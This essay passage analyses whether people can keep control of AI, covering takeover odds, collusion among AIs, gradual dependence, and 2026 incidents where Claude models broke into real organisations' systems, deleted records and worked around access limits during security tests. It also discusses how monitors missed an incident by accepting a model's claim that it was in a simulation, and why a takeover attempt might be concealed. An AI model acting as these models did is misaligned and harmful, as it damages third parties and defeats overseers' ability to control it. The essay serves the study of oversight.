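An AI with a 0.1% chance of success and a 10% chance of being permanently stopped at each attempt would have only about a 1% chance of ever succeeding, however long it kept trying. If the chance of being stopped were also 0.1%, its chance of eventually succeeding would be 50%. People therefore don't need perfect defences if they are much more likely to catch an attempt than to let it succeed, and if they respond decisively.

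The second condition could easily fail. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men, but his allies sheltered the survivors and he came back with a larger force. A company might likewise retrain an AI after a failed attempt and put it back to work. Even if the company shut it down permanently, another developer might build an AI with similar goals. People would learn from each attempt they survived, but if more capable AIs wait for better odds, most of the failures people see might come from less dangerous AIs.

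### From ability to power

The law supports people's initial advantage in resources, since an AI cannot legally own property in its own name and the police can enter a data centre. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more capable AI need not become more powerful unless people give it power. They think that AI, like electricity or the internet, is a general-purpose technology that could transform society, but that people could control it in many of the ways they control other technologies. They expect that, partly because of safety rules, organisations will take decades to adopt AI in fields where mistakes are dangerous, leaving time to learn from early failures.

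Many institutions already separate ability from power. A hospital's best surgeon can't spend its money without permission, and a brilliant young officer can't launch a missile alone. dkalish argues in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that people who fear superintelligence tend to treat capability and power as almost the same thing, so they concentrate on keeping control of very powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather use institutions, incentives and regulation to stop AI from becoming so powerful. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that most human work will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

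*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that gradual early effects would not make AI a tool like earlier ones. This is a fair criticism, because an AI, unlike electricity, could look for a way round a safety rule. dkalish also expects the profit motive and the race between the United States and China to weaken the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. For example, a hospital might wait ten years before letting an AI make decisions, but an army might do so within months if it feared its rival already had.

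Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, as the Manhattan Project illustrates. Their argument is less convincing as a prediction that people will withhold power from intelligent AI, because an AI with more freedom to act is often more useful.

### Rival AIs

People could also use AIs to restrain one another, although Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Soares all warn that the AIs might collude instead. This helps only if at least some of the AIs would expose a plot. If a plot requires the silence of ten AIs, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8^10, or 11%. Ten copies of one model in the same situation would probably all make the same choice, so the chance of silence would be close to 80%. Ten different systems therefore protect people much better than ten copies, and a thousand copies might be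 hardly better than one. Kraus suggests that developers might not need to align AIs perfectly to prevent widespread collusion. The calculation supports this if the AIs are different enough, because even a modest chance that each would report a plot makes a large conspiracy hard to keep secret.

But AIs could keep one another in check without protecting people. In the late nineteenth century, rival European states divided most of Africa among themselves by negotiation, and their rivalry did little for the Africans whose land they took. Siam (now Thailand) kept its independence, partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies. Rivalry among AIs would protect people in the long run only if at least some of the AIs wanted people to stay in charge, or if people kept something the AIs needed.

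### Gradual dependence

People could also lose control without conflict. England's queen chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade in Asia. After the company won several battles in Bengal, the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes there in 1765. By the early nineteenth century, it had an army of about 200,000, most of them Indian soldiers, and ruled much of the subcontinent. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses this as a model for AI systems that people introduce to manage trade or finance, and that gradually take over the work of government. The comparison is imperfect because the company won much of its power by force, though it also relied on Indian bankers, soldiers and princes who had their own reasons to cooperate.

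A nonviolent example is OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. The board had the legal authority to remove him, but more than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft, a major investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. The board couldn't use its authority because too many people depended on Altman, not because of a gap in intelligence between him and the directors.

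The same could happen with the AI that runs the electricity grid. After fifteen years, the engineers who knew how to run the grid by hand would have retired. The off switch would still work, but hospitals would lose power if anyone used it. The AI would not have resisted or deceived anyone, and it might not be very intelligent.

This is a serious problem for the argument that institutions will preserve control, because the institutions would become dependent on AI. That dependence is not inevitable, though. The country could train new engineers, run the grid by hand for a few days every year and buy AI from several suppliers. These measures cost money and would look wasteful as long as the AI worked well, so a company that competed on price would be tempted to cut them first.

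### What the 2026 incidents show

In 2026 several AI systems went beyond the limits people had meant to set for them, which is direct evidence about present oversight. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the computer systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. Their instructions stated that there was no internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a fuller assessment that September.

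| Model | What it did | How it understood the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put harmful software in a public library and later entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the test's fictional target, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the test |
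| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Decided that the internet was a replica, then realised that it was wrong and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Tried to abandon the task first, but could not |

Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as human operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have based such strong claims on those statements. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

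The UK's AI Security Institute had its own incident with Mythos 5, in a test where the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations.

These containment failures did not require superhuman ability. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the models did not have to break out, because the connection was open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the test environment's set-up. It also reports that OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, so better sealing alone may not be enough.

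The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records of model activity, had missed it. A second search covered about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic also reports that, before the incidents, its automated monitors had in some cases correctly flagged faulty training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. By the spring of 2026, the company was creating training tasks faster than its systems could check them.

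The incidents also show a weakness in using AIs to check other AIs. When Anthropic tried some of its newer monitors on the records, one type caught the other main incidents but would have missed the one with Mythos 5, because it read the model's reasoning and accepted the claim that everything was a simulation. The monitor made the same mistake as the model without any collusion between them. This could also happen with AIs from different companies that had learned from similar data.

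Other results are more encouraging. Monitors that can block an action before it happens reliably caught the same behaviour. In a simulated version of its test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This is some evidence that developers can correct a fault from one generation to the next, although 30% is still high and a simulation may not predict real-world behaviour. Outsiders have also gained more access. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that METR researchers can now examine Anthropic's internal systems much as its own staff can.

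None of this is evidence of superhuman planning. Each incident involved a single copy of a model that worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours on the task people had given it. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents had hidden what they did, worked with other AIs or pursued goals of their own. The company disclosed further, milder cases in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that worked around access limits or submitted a form on a real website when they should not have, with minimal effects. A skilled human hacker could have done everything in these reports.

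However, the investigators could reconstruct what happened largely because the models left full records and did not try to hide their actions. An AI planning a takeover would have strong reasons to hide its actions, and the search that missed an open attack in January would have been much less likely to find a concealed one.

The company's response is also evidence about whether a failed attempt would end an AI's chances of taking over. Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models, added safeguards and then resumed the tests. It did not withdraw Mythos 5, which some partners could still use without the usual protections against hacking. That may be a reasonable response to a reckless model with no wider aims. But if a misaligned AI's first takeover attempt looked like another testing accident, people might respond the same way and give it a second chance.
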